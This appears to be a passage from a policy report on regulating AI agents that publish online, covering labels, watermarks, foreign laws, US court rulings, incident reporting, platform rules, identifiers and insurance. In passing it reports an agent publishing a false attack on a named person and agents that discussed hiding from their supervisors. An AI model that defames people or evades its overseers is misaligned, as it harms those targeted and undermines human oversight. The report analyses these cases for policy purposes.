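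Ordinary readers also can't expect to check for the watermark themselves. Because text watermarks can be unreliable, a developer may restrict its detector to verified experts. This prevents some false accusations, since a teacher or an angry commenter can't run a weak test on someone's writing and treat the result as proof. But the public must then rely on the visible label, which the operator is responsible for providing.

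Because no accepted benchmark exists yet for judging how well a watermark works, the code also lets developers who sign it show compliance through documented tests that they run themselves, subject to review by the authorities. Tech Policy Press points out that the code sets out how to comply before anyone has agreed how to measure compliance. The code is still an advance on the voluntary promises of 2023, which the White House could not enforce, because an authority can demand the test results and fine a company whose marking doesn't work.

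### Do readers pay attention to labels?

The EU tested its icons on people in several countries before publishing them. Bontcheva and colleagues report that icons with an added word, such as "modified", were clearer and easier to notice. Signatories must put the label where readers will see it at once, for example near the headline. This addresses the problem of unnoticed labels, but readers can notice a label and still be just as persuaded by the text.

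In an American experiment, Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 people a policy message written by AI (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Most participants believed what the label said, so they hadn't overlooked it.

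This reaction may be reasonable. A good argument about ambulances is no worse because a machine wrote it, and the code's drafters say the label is meant to reveal the text's origin, not to rate its trustworthiness. Labels might matter more for a swarm, because a reader who learns that all ten opponents of the tram are AI-run accounts no longer has a reason to count them as ten opinions. The experiment didn't test this, and the operator of such a swarm is very unlikely to label it.

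Requiring labels also risks producing too many of them. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports that Google signed the code but warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. Google has an interest in fewer duties, but its point is fair. After years of cookie notices on websites, Europeans are used to clicking them away without reading them.

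No known study has measured whether Article 50 has made false or harmful posts less common. The closest is the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which found platform labels on only a third of the deepfakes they collected in August and September. But they had no comparable sample from before August, older systems were still in their grace period, and some of the posters may have been private individuals with no duty to label deepfakes.

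### Labelling and takedown laws elsewhere

Several countries, including China, South Korea and India, are developing or enforcing their own rules, according to The Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2*. The Chinese and American laws below differ from the EU's in whom they bind and what triggers them.

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
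| EU, Article 50 | Providers and professional deployers | Dealing with people, generating content, or publishing deepfakes or unreviewed public-interest text | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China's labelling measures (September 2025) | AI services, platforms and the people who post | Generating or posting AI text, pictures, sound or video | Whatever other Chinese laws provide |
| California's AI Transparency Act (August 2026) | Developers of systems with over a million monthly users, and later large platforms | Generating pictures, video or sound | $5,000 per violation per day |
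| California's bot law (2019) | Anyone using a bot to deal with Californians online | Hiding that it is a bot in order to deceive people into a purchase or influence a vote | None of its own, but the state can sue under consumer law |
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | People who publish intimate images without consent, and platforms | Publishing such an image, real or AI-made, or a victim's request to remove one | Up to two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child; civil penalties for platforms |

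China's measures cover publishing agents most fully. They apply to text and have no exception for hobbyists. Anyone who posts AI material must declare it, and the platform must check for hidden marks and add a warning to posts it suspects are AI-made. One loophole is that a service can give a user unlabelled material if the user accepts the duty to label it and the service keeps a record for six months.

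The Chinese rules are also easier to enforce, because social media users in China have to register under their real identities. The authorities can therefore find the operator of an undeclared agent far more easily than an American court could. Other countries might not want real-name registration, because it also lets the authorities find government critics.

California's AI Transparency Act doesn't apply to text, so it doesn't cover an agent like Rathbun. The bot law covers text, but only where the operator means to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote. Rathbun's website said that it was an agent, and it was neither selling anything nor campaigning in an election. A swarm that opposed the tram would break the law if it hid that it was made up of bots in order to influence a public vote on the project, but not if it was only trying to sway the council. No court is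 known to have penalised anyone under the bot law in the seven years since it took effect.

The Take It Down Act is narrower and stronger. Since May 2026, it has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, regardless of how the image was made or whether it is labeled. This gives the victim a remedy even if nobody can find the operator. Shambaugh had no such remedy and still wouldn't, because the law doesn't cover written falsehoods.

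Extending a 48-hour rule to written claims would be risky. A moderator can usually see whether a picture shows a naked person but can't tell in two days whether a shop sold recalled brakes. Even for pictures, the law protects a platform that removes something lawful in good faith and penalises one that wrongly leaves an image up. It also gives the person who posted the image no formal way to object. We should expect some wrongful removals, though we know of no independent count.

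The EU's new ban on AI tools that make such images tackles the problem earlier. William Fry explains that a provider breaks the law if its system was meant to make them, or if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A line in the terms of use is unlikely to be enough. Unusually, the legal test covers a developer's technical safeguards, and the developer has to show that they work.

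### American courts and compelled labels

A law like Article 50 would be hard to defend in court in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech or to dictate what speakers must say. In 2024, California passed a law restricting deceptive deepfakes about elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025, because it restricted speech based on its content and the state could have protected elections in less restrictive ways.

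The label was part of the dispute. The law allowed parody with a disclaimer, but the text had to be so large that it would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. A smaller label might have a better chance in court. Courts have long let governments require plain factual statements in advertising, so a labeling rule for agents that sell things is much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one for agents that discuss politics, where the worry about swarms is greatest.

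The same judge struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, ruling that Section 230 overrides it. That reasoning could hinder any state that wants platforms to police agents' posts. But Congress can write an exception to Section 230, as it in effect did for intimate images.

### Outside checks on developers

Audit and incident-reporting laws give the authorities information about a company, unlike labelling laws, which inform readers about a text. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer can change its rules, but it has to publish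 the new version with its reasons, and the state can penalise it for breaking the version in force.

The definition of an incident leaves out almost everything a publishing agent might do. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they posted on public wikis. Some of them discussed hiding from their supervisors, so a strict regulator might try to apply the deception clause, but OpenAI could reasonably reply that no catastrophe was close.

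The EU's rules for the most advanced models are broader on paper. The risks they cover include loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to The Brussels Times, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August. Manipulation could include mass persuasion by agents, but an isolated false article about one person would fall well short of the large-scale harm the rules address.

Legislators in Illinois and California considered outside audits in 2026, and proposals for mandatory incident reports have come up in Washington. The value of these measures for AI agents that publish on their own depends on what an auditor has to examine and what counts as an incident. An auditor who checks only whether a model can help build a weapon will not learn how often it makes false claims about named people.

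Lowering the threshold for reports also has a drawback. A service with 100 harmful posts a day can't send the government a separate report on each, and nobody would read them. A quarterly count would be more practical, with individual reports only when a developer's own agents published something without permission. This would have covered DSEWiki. Banks already do something similar. According to an opinion piece in the Observer, they have pooled anonymous records of their operational losses since 2002, using common definitions, and now have more than a million events on file. Companies using AI agents don't yet agree on what an AI incident is, according to the same piece.

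### Rules of the sites where agents publish

A website can act faster than a regulator and doesn't have to prove that a post is illegal, but its rules apply only on its own site. For example, Matplotlib's rule that a person must take responsibility for new code kept MJ Rathbun's code out, but it didn't apply to the website where the agent then attacked Shambaugh.

English Wikipedia requires bot operators to get approval first, use a separate account for the bot and answer for its edits. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete pages that show clear signs of unreviewed AI text, such as references to books that don't exist, without the usual week of discussion. Neither rule kept out the agents that the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2026, but the rules gave volunteers clear grounds to remove what they found. They also allow honest operators to keep running their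 bots, which do much of Wikipedia's maintenance.

GitHub allows automated accounts if a person sets up the account, accepts the site's terms and takes responsibility for what it does. Under this rule, somebody was responsible for MJ Rathbun all along. In practice, GitHub asks for a valid email address, and a victim can't identify the operator from an address that the operator can abandon.

Reddit's experience shows how little a ban can do by itself. The forum in the Zurich experiment already prohibited undisclosed AI comments, but its moderators didn't notice the researchers' accounts. Afterwards Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would need to know whether a user was human and would use outside services to check, but did not want to know the user's name.

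Huffman's plan shows a problem with any rule that agents must declare themselves. Honest operators will comply, but to catch the others, a site has to tell undeclared agents from people, which gets harder to do from the text as agents' writing improves. The site may end up asking people to prove that they are human. That would burden all human users, including those who have no suitable phone or documents, or who have good reason not to trust a checking service.

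### Identifiers and anonymous speech

An identifier would tie each agent to a responsible operator, as a number plate ties a car to its keeper. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets, which hold officially verified facts about a person or company, could also hold proof of an agent's identity and permissions. A website could check this proof before accepting a post. If GitHub had required it, Shambaugh would have known within minutes whom to contact, or at least that somebody knew who the operator was.

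Under the scheme, a trusted body could hold the operator's name, give readers only a number, and disclose the name if a court ordered it. The victim of a false article would avoid most of the search for the operator through hosts and email companies, and a judge would still decide whether to release the name.

The strongest argument against identifiers is that anonymous writing has value and that records leak. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because people with unpopular views may fear retaliation. A whistleblower who uses an agent to publish documents, or to disguise a recognisable writing style, has the same fear.

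South Korea tried a broader version with people, requiring large websites from 2007 to verify the identity of anyone who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one company's sites. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down the next year, finding no evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly. Some users had moved to foreign sites. Agents could move even more easily, since their operators can host a blog anywhere.

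Requiring identifiers only for agents would collect much less data than the Korean rule did. It would make the most sense on sites where an agent can do damage quickly and people already expect some accountability, such as code repositories and public consultations. It would do little about an agent that publishes on its operator's own website, unless search engines and social networks also refused to spread posts from agents without identifiers. Neither measure is in general use, so there is no evidence of how well they work.

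### Insurance and large customers

The private rules with the most money behind them may come from insurers. According to the Observer, an insurer can't price a risk it can't measure, so it needs a standard to judge companies by. Insurers that covered hacking required a second login step as well as a password, and companies adopted it to keep their cover. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents developed with input from companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, could work the same way. Independent auditors check whether a company meets it, and insurers have begun writing policies based on it.

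Big customers can make similar demands. A bank or hospital group that buys an agent can require independent test results, access to evidence after an incident and the right to suspend the product. These demands directly address one weakness of self-regulation, because a developer that can't prove its claims loses the sale. However, the Observer piece is an argument by someone who advises companies, and it offers no figures showing that AIUC-1 has reduced incidents. It also concedes that companies have reasons to settle for weak standards or underreport incidents.

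Insurance is unlikely to do much for small operators. The 10,000 unreviewed shop blogs cause about $104,000 of harm a year, or $10.40 per shop, and a premium of that size can't cover an audit. The premium might be even lower, because liability insurance pays only when a victim has a claim worth making, and few of these victims would.

Insurers are more likely to influence newspapers than anonymous hobbyists, who don't buy insurance. One lost defamation case can cost a newspaper millions, so its insurer has good reason to ask whether a person reads what its AI agent writes. The newspaper has good reason to answer truthfully, because an insurer may refuse to pay a customer that lied.
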